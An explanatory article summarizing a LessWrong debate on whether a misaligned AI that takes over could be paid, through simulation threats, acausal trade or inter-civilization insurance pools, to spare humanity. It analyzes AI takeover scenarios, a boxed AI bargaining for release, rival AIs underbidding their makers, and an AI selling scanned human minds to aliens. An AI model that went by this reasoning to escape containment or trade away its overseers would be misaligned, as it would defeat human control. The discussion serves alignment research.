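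Matolcsi replied that the same penalty applies to the real world. Suppose an AI starts out with a two-in-three chance of being in a simulation, as in his earlier example. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 meters per second squared and that a man called Sam Altman created it. Some of these facts may be very unlikely in the real world, but the AI can't know which. The facts are equally surprising to it whether or not it is in a simulation, so its estimate should stay at two in three.

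The commenter dxu supported Soares by imagining a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could produce its observations and favors the shorter ones. A program for an AI in the real world has to compute the branches of physics and pick one out. For a simulated AI, the program also has to find a simulation inside that branch, so it is longer and less probable. Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that the program has to find a planet in either case, whether Earth or one with a server on it, and then find the AI there. Soares answered that the simulators could have run any of 2ᴺ simulations, and that specifying which one they ran takes another *N* bits.

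### What Soares conceded

When neither side changed its position, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that impartial judges would agree with him. Soares was willing, and they began working out the terms in a private document. Before they finished, Matolcsi changed his mind on two points, which Soares reported in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

Soares accepted that the simulators' uncertainty doesn't have to make their simulations any less real. They may have very little idea which civilizations fell elsewhere, but every simulation they run takes place in a branch with substantial measure. They could avoid guessing by watching planets in their own territory until an evolved species was about to launch a misaligned AI, and using that AI as their sample. Such species may not exist nearby, and hiding from them may take a lot of resources, but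 Soares agreed that a world without either problem was enough to make the point.

He also accepted that an AI should take the offer even if the simulators' guesses are spread very widely. This holds only if the simulations are convincing and the AI can't predict any difference between what simulated and real AIs want. AIs that accept will then control more of the quantum multiverse together, so each can expect to control more. The second condition is necessary because, if simulated AIs predictably wanted corkscrews, an AI that wanted paperclips could infer that it was real.

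Soares therefore withdrew his claim that simulators would fail because they could not concentrate their guesses on sufficiently real AIs, calling the argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He also withdrew his guess about how much entropy would be left over and granted that his arguments had wrongly implied that almost no aliens would rescue people because of a bargain.

He still thought that the scheme amounted to an AI selling its makers to aliens in its own universe, that hiding from the AI achieved nothing, and that people should expect a strange future rather than a pleasant one. The concession also does not resolve his doubts about how many branches succeed. It removes a penalty of 50 or 1,000 bits from the price, but if success takes 75 coincidences, the survivors have no more to pay with than before.

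A commenter then objected that Soares had conceded too much. If the simulators' guesses are spread over vastly more histories than ever happen, nearly all the worlds they might simulate exist nowhere else. Only a tiny fraction of those worlds would look exactly like physical reality, so the simulations they run should usually be distinguishable from it. An ideal reasoner in a world that matches real physics, and that no simulator happened to run, could correctly conclude that it is not in a simulation.

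The commenter acknowledged that this relies on a reasoner able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, but still thought it was the right way to model the problem. Soares partly agreed. He thought even a superintelligence would struggle to convince a simulated one that it might be in the real world, unless the simulators interfered with its internal checks. Such interference would strain any trade and come close to a threat. If the simulators couldn't convince it, they would have far less to bargain with. But he thought this mostly didn't matter, because they could still use AIs built by real aliens in their own territory.

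The objection applies most strongly to a mature AI with the computing power to examine its world closely, but Matolcsi wants a much younger AI to make a commitment. His fallback uses physical planets, where the AI would be studying real physics.

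## Insurance between civilizations that do not know whether they will succeed

If alignment was so hard that nearly every human branch failed, the few human survivors have too few resources to rescue the rest, but some other species might have enough. Greenblatt suggested this to Soares in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Every evolved species about to build AI risks failing, and none knows beforehand how competent it is. Each could therefore commit to paying for the others' survival if it succeeds, much as homeowners pay into a fund before anyone's house burns down.

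Greenblatt first made the looser claim that evolved life in general would spend about a millionth of its resources on saving strangers from AIs. Soares was willing to suppose that alien species succeed about 1% of the time, but he expected those that succeeded to spend those resources on their own kind. He saw nothing in decision theory that would make them pay for "particularly foolish and doomed aliens". Greenblatt granted that a species has a clearer reason to pay for itself than for others, and that he had confused the two cases. He tried to connect them with the insurance pool.

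Matolcsi came to like this framing and wrote that he would emphasize it more if he were starting again. He would also insure against living in a small universe, so that civilizations that align their AI and turn out to be in an unusually large universe rescue everyone else. Greenblatt doubted that this extension would work as stated.

### Three planets

Greenblatt's example has three inhabited planets of equal measure in one universe, so the civilizations that grow out of them can eventually meet and trade. Each planet has an independent 50% chance of losing control to a misaligned AI, and everyone knows this. The inhabitants would give up as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that those who keep control will pay the misaligned AIs on the other planets to leave people alive. Inhabitants who would not have paid if they had kept control get no help if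 they lose it.

| Planets that succeed | Probability | Planets whose people live without the pool | Planets whose people live with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without the pool, the people of any one planet have a 50% chance of survival. With it, they die only if all three planets fail, so their chance rises to 87.5%. A planet pays only if it succeeds and at least one other fails, which happens three times in eight, so its expected payment is at most one part in 2,700 of its future.

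The AIs should be content too. In the worst case, a single winner divides its thousandth between two AIs, and each gets one part in 2,000 of what a planet's civilization would own. That is 2.5 million times what an AI loses from a year's delay at Ord's rate, so the winners could offer far less than their limit.

The result depends on the risks being independent. If a single fact about AI settles the outcome on all three planets, they either all succeed or all fail, so there is never a successful planet to help a failed one. The pool then leaves the chance of survival at 50%.

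Real risks would lie somewhere in between. Let *w* be the probability that a common cause decides the outcome for every member alike, and suppose that otherwise each member's fate is a separate coin toss. In a pool of *n* planets, each has a survival chance of

*w*/2 + (1 − *w*) × (1 − 1/2ⁿ).

| Chance of a common cause | Survival with 3 planets | With 10 planets | With any number |
|---|---|---|---|
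| 0% | 87.5% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 69% | 75% | at most 75% |
| 90% | 54% | 55% | at most 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding members protects each planet against its own bad luck, but no number of them protects it against the common cause.

### Paying after the outcome is known

A civilization that has already succeeded at alignment no longer needs insurance, so it needs another reason to pay. Greenblatt's answer relies on a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

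A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it foresees that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money. Paying now gets you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so it hands over the $100. A winning planet is in the same position. It can only lose by paying, but a policy of paying is what would have saved its people if they had failed.

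Some people think this gets rationality wrong. One commenter under Matolcsi's post said he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he also cared about worlds he now knows are not real. Another thinks UDT is better than any other specific theory he knows, but no longer fully endorses it because it has too many open problems.

Soares accepts this kind of reasoning. He illustrates it with Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveler stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay on reaching town. Soares would pay once in town, and he denies that a promise has anything to do with it. When he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert. He expects competent civilizations to think the same way, looking for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and paying whoever could rescue them in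 those branches. But he doubts that this gives them a reason to pay for humanity.

### The smoker who wants to join

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumor in his throat who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. The other members might give him something out of charity, but they won't insure him. He can protest that before they opened their eyes or felt their throats, they didn't know who had a tumor and would have wanted to join. They will answer that they don't smoke. Smoking stands for humanity's incompetence, and the tumor for its approaching death by AI.

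Soares objects that a competent species can refine its estimate of its own risk of failure by thinking a little longer. If it finds that the risk is low, it has no reason to share the risks of species that are likely to fail. Each departure makes the pool less useful to the species that remain, until only those bound to fail are left to insure one another.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at ten, before he took up smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. If ten-year-olds could bind themselves to give up a millionth of any such fortune, most of them would sign, because the money would buy excellent health insurance for everyone who stayed poor. Real people buy life insurance early for this reason. They don't insure their whole income in childhood, which he attributed to irrationality, legal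 obstacles and adverse selection, the tendency of people at high risk to be the most eager to buy insurance.

He made the same point about the planets, which would all do better to sign before learning their own risk of takeover. Suppose each could work out for certain whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. If they all did this before signing, the safe planets would decline and the doomed ones would have nobody to insure them, so everyone's chance of survival would go back to 50%.

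Not knowing whether they will succeed gives civilizations a good reason to want an insurance agreement, but nobody has signed one. Unlike the ten-year-olds, who have a contract and a court to enforce it, civilizations have only their decision theory to bind them. Matolcsi concedes that the most competent civilizations lose their incentive to join once they know how competent they are. He hopes that in some sense they already joined before they knew this, which is true only if they follow something like updateless decision theory (UDT).

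### A contract that is void if you read it

Greenblatt thought counterfactual mugging covered this case exactly. He replaced the coin flip with whether the 20th digit of pi is odd. The predictor didn't know the digit when it made the offer, but the agent could look it up. A UDT agent still pays, so a species that could find out how competent it is should still pay its premium.

Soares answered that the cases differ in what the agent has to ignore. If the predictor is naive, the agent does best by working out the digit and paying only in the case that isn't real. A more careful predictor will therefore reward the agent only if its decision doesn't depend on the digit, though the agent may know what the digit is. Before accepting, the agent should ask whether the reward is worth more than the freedom to use that knowledge.

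Ignoring a late digit of pi means giving up almost nothing, but a species that ignores its own competence must decide without using the abilities that make it competent. Soares thinks a species asked to do this should refuse. He wrote out the policy as he imagined a competent species would read it. The species pays a millionth of everything it owns, and if it fails, the surviving members will try to pay its AI to spare it. The offer is valid only if the species' reasoning doesn't depend on how competent it is and is not especially skilled. He compares this to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print, and he thinks a sensible customer would suspect a swindle.

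Soares said this argument was not conclusive. He guessed that the species willing to join would mostly be about as likely to fail as humanity, and would bring far more failed branches to the pool than successful ones.

### Other uses for an insurance budget

Even a species that wants insurance can spend its budget elsewhere. For example, a competent civilization might contain a small group of rogues who might launch an AI before it is ready. The civilization could study the rogues, work out fairly precisely what their AI would want, and make that AI an offer directly. This would protect its own people against a danger it understands. Soares expects many such opportunities and thinks they would use up the budget before any of it went to humanity.

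He also expects competent species to prefer partners who can see them and respond to what they do. Present-day humans can't tell whether any alien has paid, so they can't make their conduct depend on it. They can only declare that they intend to pay for strangers if they succeed. And a species that wants to help the dead could recreate them in a rescue simulation without paying the AI.

Greenblatt thought these objections were aimed at one version of the scheme, which he didn't claim was the best. He pointed out that nobody has to work out the terms today, because a civilization that succeeds will have plenty of time to find a better arrangement and needs only one that works. He expected one to exist because staying alive takes far fewer resources than people would give for it.

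Greenblatt also denied that humanity would have to fool anyone more competent. He took Soares to believe that the chance of an AI takeover is 80–90%, which would leave humanity a 10–20% chance of being a winner that pays. He would restrict the pool to civilizations that look about as competent to Soares as ours does, though he admitted that this line was arbitrary. If each civilization has an independent 85% chance of failing, a pool of three gives each member a 39% chance of survival, and a pool of 20 gives each a 96% chance. Premiums would be higher than in a safer group because each winner would have to cover between five and six losers on average.

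This is a good answer to the smoker analogy because every civilization in the pool shows the same warning sign, the equivalent of the smoker's cough. But it fails if that sign has the same cause in all of them, since they could then all fail together, leaving none to compensate the others.

### How closely failures are correlated

Greenblatt expected Soares to say that takeovers are highly correlated among civilizations like ours. He thought the pool would still have enough resources even in the worst tenth of possibilities, in which an AI takes over here and the facts about alignment are unfavorable. In those cases, he argued, more than 0.1% of similar civilizations should keep control of their universes, which would "easily" be enough to bail out the rest. This assumes that civilizations with more measure are not much more likely to fail. His actual guess is that 30% of similar civilizations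 succeed in those cases, and he puts the overall chance of takeover here at about 35%.

The condition for a deal is *s* × *y* > *f* × *c*, where *s* and *f* are the shares of the pool that succeed and fail, and *y* is what each winner pays.

| Share of members that succeed | Payment by each winner | Delay covered at Ord's rate | Delay covered at Matolcsi's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 million years | 43,000 years |
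| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6 months | 4 days |

So Greenblatt is right that 0.1% of members succeeding is enough to make up for lost galaxies, provided that the winners pay a thousandth of their universes and not a millionth. But it is not enough to persuade an AI to accept more than a tiny risk of losing everything. If 0.1% of members each pay a thousandth, the pool has about a millionth of a universe for each failure, which only just balances a one-in-a-million increase in that risk. If a violent takeover raised the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, the pool would have to pay 10,000 times as much to prevent it. Even if 30% of members succeeded, the payment would be less than a twentieth of what was needed.

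Soares used less generous terms when he summed up Greenblatt's case. In his version each winner pays a millionth, one member in a thousand succeeds, and the AI demands a thousand times its loss to cover the distance, the transaction costs and competing offers. That leaves

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

of a universe to spend on each failed species. This is at least a billion stars, but it makes up for less than two days of delay at Ord's rate, and less than an hour at Matolcsi's bound. To cover a year on these terms, the winners would have to pay one part in 5,000 at Ord's rate or 1% at the bound.

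Soares objected mainly to the 0.1% figure. Much of the probability he gives to human extinction comes from worlds where a civilization as competent as dath ilan could solve alignment but Earth is nowhere near able to. In those worlds, aliens who resemble us are nowhere near able to either. A pool of such species would be little better than a pool of all the human branches of the last 12,000 years, and he doubts that even 1% of those branches survive if ours fails.

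The disagreement between Greenblatt and Soares comes down to how much competence varies among civilizations that look alike to us. Suppose, for illustration, that competence follows a bell curve. Greenblatt's figure of 0.1% is then right if solving alignment takes a civilization about three standard deviations above the average. If it takes five standard deviations, roughly one civilization in 3.5 million succeeds, and if it takes ten, the share is below Soares's 2⁻⁷⁵. Nobody has observed a second civilization, so there is no evidence about the width of this curve. Admitting more competent species to the insurance arrangement would raise the share that succeed, but those species have the best reasons not to join.

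### The aligned AI as the party to the deal

A later commenter thought both sides had misidentified the parties. People today can't make their decisions depend on what aliens do or rescue anyone. The party acting for humanity is the aligned AI that people would build if they succeeded. This AI can study other civilizations in detail, so the complaint that we can't see our partners doesn't apply to it.

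The change also weakens Soares's argument about the fine print. A species' competence may be connected to how its members think, but there is no obvious reason for it to be connected to how their aligned AI thinks. According to the commenter, whether a species succeeds depends on both physical facts about its history and logical facts about what sort of AI a species with that history tends to build. An insurer could take all the physical facts into account and ignore only some of the logical ones, which would be much more like ignoring a digit of pi.

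On this view, the other parties can trade with humanity's aligned AI even if it never exists. They discount its resources by the probability that it exists, as judged before they work out whether it does. That probability would be about 15% on the view that Greenblatt attributed to Soares, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. The trade also wouldn't have to compete for a fixed insurance budget, because humanity's AI is willing to accept terms that leave its partners with more resources on average.

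This changes how correlation affects the pool. Suppose one logical fact determines whether alignment succeeds on all three planets. If alignment is easy, all three succeed and no AI needs paying, but the civilizations could still make some paperclips for the sake of the AIs that would have taken over if alignment had been hard. If alignment is hard, all three fail and no one pays, but an AI that reasons in the same way would spare people because of the paperclips that would have been made if alignment had been easy. Everyone could then survive even though the risks are perfectly correlated.

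The winners now have to spend real resources on behalf of people who logically could not have existed, and the AI has to do the same for paperclips. The commenter admits that someone buying insurance has a reason to prefer partners who do exist, because insurance is meant to avoid a bad outcome in the actual world. He is also unsure how many misaligned AIs would follow UDT, and lists other ways the trade could fail. An AI might have a better offer that needs all its resources at once, finding partners might use more resources than the trade is worth, or the buyers might put too many restrictions on how the AI uses the resources it receives.

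Even so, he guesses that there is a 30% chance of humanity substantially surviving a misaligned AI through such insurance, if nothing that takes fewer resources has already saved it. At the end of his exchange with Soares, Greenblatt similarly said that he thinks kindness is more likely than insurance to secure human survival, but that insurance has perhaps a 35% chance of making a difference on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's. Soares concluded that premiums would be high and that members' failures would be correlated. He also worried that alien insurers might buy the wrong thing, such as freedom and a budget of wishes for each person, which many people would not survive.

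### Evidential cooperation

A winner might also pay because its choice is evidence of what other winners choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of yourself, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that reason somewhat as we do, so helping them is evidence that they help us. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

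Suppose that paying for one dead alien species loses a human civilization one unit of value, and that it gains *b* units if an alien winner pays for a dead human civilization. Let *d* be how much more likely the alien is to pay if the humans do. For a single exchange of this kind, the humans should pay when

*d* × *b* > 1.

If saving an Earth is worth a thousand times the payment, the humans' choice has to raise the probability of saving one by only a tenth of a percentage point.

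Matolcsi relied on a link of this sort when he said that humanity's own decision to pay helps to save it. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says that she would do the same if she were big and strong. He thought the child deserves almost none of the credit, even though she may share some of the fireman's reasoning. Matolcsi agreed that the comparison would be fair if dath ilan did the rescuing, but thought it failed if the rescuers were genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions would resemble ours much more closely. Alien insurers are presumably even less like us than dath ilan is.

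A weak link matters less if *b* is large, but *b* has to be large for the aliens as well. A competent species has few dead of its own and can cover them from its own resources. If humans win in only one branch in a billion, they have almost nothing to offer such a species in return, so it has little reason to insure them. Evidential cooperation therefore works best among species that still don't know which of them are competent, or that agree to reason as if they didn't. Their decisions are also more likely to match before the outcome, when they all face the same choice, than afterwards, when winners and losers face different ones.

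The commenter who gave insurance a 30% chance put the chance of surviving through something like evidential cooperation at 15%. A larger universe doesn't remove the correlation between failures, because alignment may be equally hard everywhere.

### Choosing a strategy at random

In May 2025 a LessWrong user suggested that civilizations could reduce this correlation on purpose. If similar species reason alike, they will tend to choose the same approach to AI, and if it is the wrong one they will all die. Each could instead draw a random number on a date fixed in advance. If the number fell in the top 5%, humanity would stop arguing and follow the most pessimistic safety advice available, that of Soares's institute. Reluctant people could insist on the top 1%.

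Suppose the usual approach always fails when alignment is hard, but the pessimistic one works half the time. In those hard worlds, a 5% lottery would save 2.5% of civilizations, when all would otherwise have died. To cover a year's delay in the rest, the saved civilizations would have to give up about one part in 125 million of their resources at Ord's rate, or one in 2.5 million at Matolcsi's bound. If the lottery number came from a quantum source, some of Earth's branches would be among those saved.

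The lottery helps only if some available strategy works in the hard worlds and a civilization that draws that strategy carries it out. It also requires some civilizations to do what they believe is second best. A total utilitarian would object that this lowers the expected number of happy lives, even though it raises the chance that some civilization survives to rescue the others.

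## Whether other civilizations can outbid humanity

A successful branch or an insurance pool could offer an AI far more than it loses by sparing people, and the AI might still refuse because someone else had offered more. An AI that accepts payment from people it will never meet could also accept payment from aliens, or from AIs that won in other branches, in exchange for using its universe in ways they like. If others are bidding, humanity's payment has to beat the best of their offers as well as what the AI could make from the same resources itself.

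In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares asked why distant benefactors would pay for people rather than for giant gold obelisks. Anyone rich enough to pay has many things to care about, and he expected such benefactors to spread their concern thinly. He doubted that "a star system for your creators" would be the winning bid even if star systems were up for auction.

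In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave the example of an AI in another doomed branch, which could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer here turns its last planet into staples. If that AI's branch has more measure than the one where humans survived, each of its planets counts for more than one of the survivors' planets. Soares suspected that the survivors would have to hand over almost everything they owned to outbid such AIs, if they could do so at all.

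There may be many informed buyers. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* points out that a trader would want to simulate a world like ours to learn who ends up in power, what they value and whether they would trade. Somebody who simulated Earth for entertainment could sell the same information to neighbors who wanted to trade.

Matolcsi lists a related way his plan could fail. An AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all, or it might obey the ones that seem most likely, who may not care about people. He thinks this is unlikely. Soares replied that most of the competing offers probably wouldn't come from simulators anyway.

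### A small auction

Matolcsi's main answer is that humanity wants Earth in particular, and hardly anyone else does. He would give up a galaxy in a successful branch to keep Earth in a failed one, and an AI with nothing to protect on Earth has no reason to offer as much.

A simple auction shows how far this answer goes. Suppose that each bidder weighs outcomes by measure, and that Earth is worth *v* ordinary planets to it. As before, *f* is the measure of the failed branches, and *m* is the measure of the branches where the bidder lives. If it pays *k* of its own planets, it gives up *k* × *m* and gains *v* × *f*, so the most it will pay is

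*k* = *v* × *f* / *m*.

The AI in the failed branches values this payment at *k* × *m* / *f* planets, which equals *v* because the measures cancel. A bidder with little measure is willing to offer more planets, but each one is worth less to the AI. Measure only matters when the bidder doesn't have enough planets to offer as many as it is willing to.

In the table, every bidder owns 10²² planets, roughly one for each reachable star. Humans value Earth as much as a million other planets. Some aliens want Earth's people for their own purposes and value them as much as a billion planets.

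| Bidder | Measure, compared with the failed branches | Most it would pay, in its own planets | Value of that bid to the AI, in planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, using Earth itself | 1 | – | 1 |
| Staple maker in common branches | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Staple maker in rare branches | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Humans | 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |
| Humans, if success is extremely rare | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10²² (everything) | 10,000 |
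| Aliens who want the people | 0.01 | 100 billion | 1 billion |

Humans lose the bidding if the aliens take part. If the only other bidders are staple makers, humans win easily and pay little more than a hundred of their own planets, because they just have to beat the runner-up.

The table also shows that the offer of two planets for one can't benefit both sides if the AI making it has linear returns. Suppose that AI's branch has twice the measure of the failed ones. Its two planets would be worth four to the paperclip maximizer, but the AI would give up four planets' worth of staples to gain one. The AI gains from the exchange only if its branch has less than half the measure of the failed ones, and then its two planets are worth less than one to the paperclip maximizer.

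TsviBT, another commenter, argued that swapping one planet for another makes nobody better off and wastes some effort, so if humanity had 10% of the measure, it could save at most 10% of Earths. After Matolcsi pointed out that he values Earth far more than most AIs do, TsviBT agreed that humanity could save many more.

AIs with linear returns might still find bargains with one another. In Matolcsi's example, they make an object that works as both a paperclip and a corkscrew, if that is more efficient than making the two separately. Such deals change what the AI builds on its other planets but don't affect the bidding for Earth.

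Soares's 2022 post argued that, because of transaction costs, a paperclip maximizer can make paperclips most efficiently in its own universe. This helps Matolcsi, because the same reasoning implies that a staple maker can make staples most efficiently in a universe it already controls. But it also rules out some of humanity's potential friends. Kind aliens who simply want more flourishing civilizations can create them most efficiently where somebody has already built an aligned AI, and Soares expects them to do most of their good there.

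### When rivals raise the price of every planet

Some rivals might offer more than one of their own planets in exchange for one, without caring which one they get. For example, an AI might want at least a few staples in as many branches as possible. It would give up many planets in its own branch for its first planet in a new one, but any barren planet would do. A paperclip maximizer with 10²² planets can sell it a barren one and still leave Earth alone.

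Buyers like this threaten Earth only if, together, they want everything the AI has. In that case, every planet has a higher price, including Earth. The AI also loses more by delaying, because it could have sold the galaxies that it loses while it waits.

The price is limited because the buyers can't spend more than they own. Suppose their branches have *B* times the measure of the failed ones, and each branch contains a universe of the same size. Even if the buyers spent everything on the planets in the failed branches, they could pay an average of only *B* planets for each.

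If *B* is 100, competition can multiply what humans have to pay by up to 100. Without competition, humans with 1% of the measure would need one part in 50 million of their resources to make up for a year's delay at Ord's rate, or one part in a million at Matolcsi's upper bound. With competition, they would need up to one part in 500,000 or one part in 10,000, respectively, which are still small fractions.

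Soares suspects that the price will reach almost everything the survivors own. For that to happen, *B* would have to be about 50 million at Ord's rate, or a million at the upper bound. But if only one branch in a billion succeeds, a year's delay already takes a fifth of the survivors' resources, and a fivefold increase would take all of them. His pessimism about the price is therefore most convincing if he is also right that success is extremely rare.

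### Buyers who want these people

Aliens who would be satisfied only by Earth are harder to dismiss as rival bidders. Matolcsi accepts that they could compete for it but thinks they will be quite rare. Greenblatt imagines aliens who would spend a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilization, but he doubts they would win the bidding. A commenter under Soares's post is more worried, noting that kind aliens may not be the only ones trying to influence what happens to human bodies and minds, and that others may have a frightening morality.

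Such aliens wouldn't have to be common. If humans have 1% of the measure and pay one part in ten million of their resources, which Matolcsi thinks would be easy to raise, their bid is worth a billionth of a universe to the AI. Aliens obsessed enough to spend everything could match that with a billionth of the measure of the failed branches. Humans could then raise their bid, but only up to a limit.

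The better defense of Matolcsi's answer is that an obsession with humans is very specific. Aliens who had never met us would have to pick us out from all the species that might have evolved. If any doomed species would satisfy them, they could look for one that nobody else is trying to save, just as the staple maker can take a barren rock. Humans would still have to compete with aliens who wanted every species, or who had a particular reason to want ours.

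Some bids can also succeed together. If one buyer wants Earth's people alive and another wants its whales alive, the AI can satisfy both by leaving the planet alone, and their payments add up. A rival bid hurts humanity only if fulfilling it is incompatible with people living freely on Earth.

Greenblatt pointed out that only one party can decide what happens to the physical Earth, but an AI that has scanned a person's brain can sell copies of the scan to several buyers. The aliens with their rituals would not stop a kinder buyer from getting a copy, and might even help by paying part of the cost of saving the person.

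But Greenblatt added that people might not want their uploaded minds used for alien rituals. A buyer who cares about this has to pay the AI not to sell the scan to anyone else, which means outbidding every other customer, because anyone who buys one copy can make more.

Kind buyers are also at a disadvantage because they can free-ride on one another. In the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a skeptic noted that there are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all. Each can study only a sample, which tempts it to benefit from what others have paid for without contributing, and trade could break down as a result. The same temptation applies to sparing people, since everyone who wants humans to live freely gets their wish as soon as anyone pays for it. Aliens who want the humans for themselves don't have this problem, because they get nothing unless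 they pay.

A hopeful reply to the skeptic argued that if each civilization simulates a million others, each is also simulated about a million times on average. A civilization could reward only those it sees rewarding the civilizations they simulate, so freeloaders would get nothing. The reply acknowledged that it is less clear whether civilizations could arrive at this arrangement.

### Older and larger coalitions

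TsviBT also worried that AIs would attend first to the wishes of a coalition with far more measure than humanity. A coalition could have this advantage just because its ancestors had an earlier chance to develop intelligence. TsviBT's example was the Pseudosuchians, the reptile group that includes crocodiles and their extinct relatives.

Suppose that, as of the Triassic period, crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilization that built an AI aligned with its values. Crocodile-descended civilizations would then control 20% of the branches from that point. Humans might evolve in only 5% of these branches and succeed at alignment in only 0.01% of the total. The crocodiles' descendants would have 2,000 times the measure of successful humans, so they could match everything those humans owned by spending 1/2,000 of their own resources.

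A misaligned AI that noticed this might commit to finding out what the dominant coalition wanted before it considered humans. TsviBT admitted that humans are easier for the AI to understand, because it can observe them directly. But an AI that can bargain with the imagined descendants of humans has already done most of the hard work, and learning to bargain with the descendants of crocodiles or crows might take little more. The much larger payment could make that extra work worthwhile.

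The coalition still needs a reason to spend its wealth here. By TsviBT's figures, AIs that humans failed to align control 4.99% of the branches. The crocodiles' descendants could buy everything those AIs have for about a quarter of their own resources, but with linear returns they would only break even. The successful humans could compensate those AIs for a year's delay, at Ord's rate, with one part in ten million of what they own, or one part in 200,000 at the upper bound. They could do this despite being 2,000 times poorer than the largest coalition, as long as the coalition doesn't want the same thing.

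TsviBT suggested that if a misaligned AI should be nice to humans because humans' descendants may be watching, then people should avoid seriously offending civilizations descended from crows, whales or elephants. A crow-descended civilization might want to reward humans for treating crows well.

Matolcsi thought humans would have a motive to pay that a civilization descended from crows would lack. Some people in a successful human future will remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families and wishing that somebody had given it a reason not to. No crow felt that way about primates 50 million years ago. He doesn't expect the crows' descendants to care much about their less intelligent relatives, since people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. Even if they did care and asked an AI to treat crows well, it could usually do so and still let people live. A powerful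 coalition that objected to how humans behave and wanted Earth without them would be more dangerous.

Large coalitions might also exist within our own universe. A late commenter under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* considered what they could offer a misaligned AI. Suppose people have locked the AI in a box and will release it only if it promises them a share of the universe. The AI could refuse and stay in the box. Aliens would eventually reach this region, find nobody able to defend it, and reward the AI for leaving it open to them.

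But the aliens would arrive later than the AI could have, so they can't fully compensate it for staying in the box. They would lose whatever it could have done with the region in the meantime. As long as the people ask for less than the value of that lost time, the AI does better by accepting the people's terms. If aliens are rare, that value could be most of what anyone starting from Earth could ever reach.

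A second AI company could play the same role as the aliens. Soares had warned that its AI could underbid the people holding the first AI. If the first AI wants paperclips and the second wants staples, the first might let itself stay locked up in exchange for a promise that the second will devote three quarters of the universe to paperclips. The people would lose if they demanded half, because the second AI would keep only a quarter. But if the second AI is six months behind, some of the universe will be out of its reach, and the commenter thought the people could still bargain for "a solid galaxy or ten". One planet is far below that limit, but a year's delay might not be, because it loses about three galaxies.

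### AIs that anyone could persuade

Greenblatt thought that humanity would gain little from an AI that is unusually easy to influence, because of competition from everyone else who could influence it. If the AI cares only about surviving, for instance, humans might hope to get its whole universe in return for a promise to keep it running. But others could make the same sort of promise, and they would outbid each other until the AI's resources were hardly worth buying.

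A standard economic model of contests shows how quickly the profit disappears. Suppose *n* civilizations want the AI's universe equally, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of what they all spend on persuasion. Each then does best by spending

(*n* − 1) / *n*²

of the universe's value, and its average profit is 1/*n*² of that value. A lone bidder can get the universe for almost nothing. With two bidders, each spends a quarter of its value and makes an average profit of another quarter. With ten, each spends 9% to make an average profit of 1%, and with a thousand, the profit is one part in a million.

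In Greenblatt's view, such an AI soon has no influence over its own universe, and the outcome depends on who persuaded it. Humans can still bargain with the civilizations that did. If aliens with linear returns to resources take over the AI's universe, they may be as willing as a paperclip maximizer to trade one planet for ten. So humanity can still hope to save Earth, but not to get the rest of the universe for little in return.

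Matolcsi largely agreed, but still thought there was some chance that a young AI would think of human simulators first, in which case humans might get their concessions before it made other unwise deals. This is most plausible for an AI that has just taken over, since it has human writing at hand and may not have considered simulators from other civilizations. But it depends on the AI keeping its first promise when it later thinks of better offers.

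### Selling stored minds to aliens

Soares thinks that if anyone pays for humans, the buyers will more likely be aliens whom the AI meets. Before destroying humanity, the AI could scan people's brains and store the scans in case it later met a civilization that wanted them. The aliens would pay in paperclips, or in materials for making them, and might run the minds in a small part of their own territory.

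This sale requires much less of the AI. The buyer is in the AI's own branch and can pay on the spot, so the AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory or any belief about simulations, and it doesn't have to discount the payment by the measure of a distant branch. It only has to expect that somebody might want the scans, which take almost no resources to store. Soares argued in 2022 that anyone hoping for help from distant benefactors should think about this simpler case first, because the extra step of bargaining between branches makes it easy to overlook whether the benefactors are nice.

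The sale requires aliens close enough to meet, and Matolcsi estimates that any expanding ones are at least 100 million light-years away. It also would not keep people physically alive. Soares described the result as humanity destroying everything of value in its part of the universe, getting itself killed, and then "banking on the competence and compassion of aliens."

He doesn't expect the aliens to give people the lives they would have chosen. Many different beings might buy human minds, and he thinks humanity's friends would be "few and far between among them". Some buyers might want to turn people into the kind of creatures they prefer. Even if distant bidders beat the local ones, he guesses that the winners would look more like a coalition of kind aliens than like our surviving counterparts.

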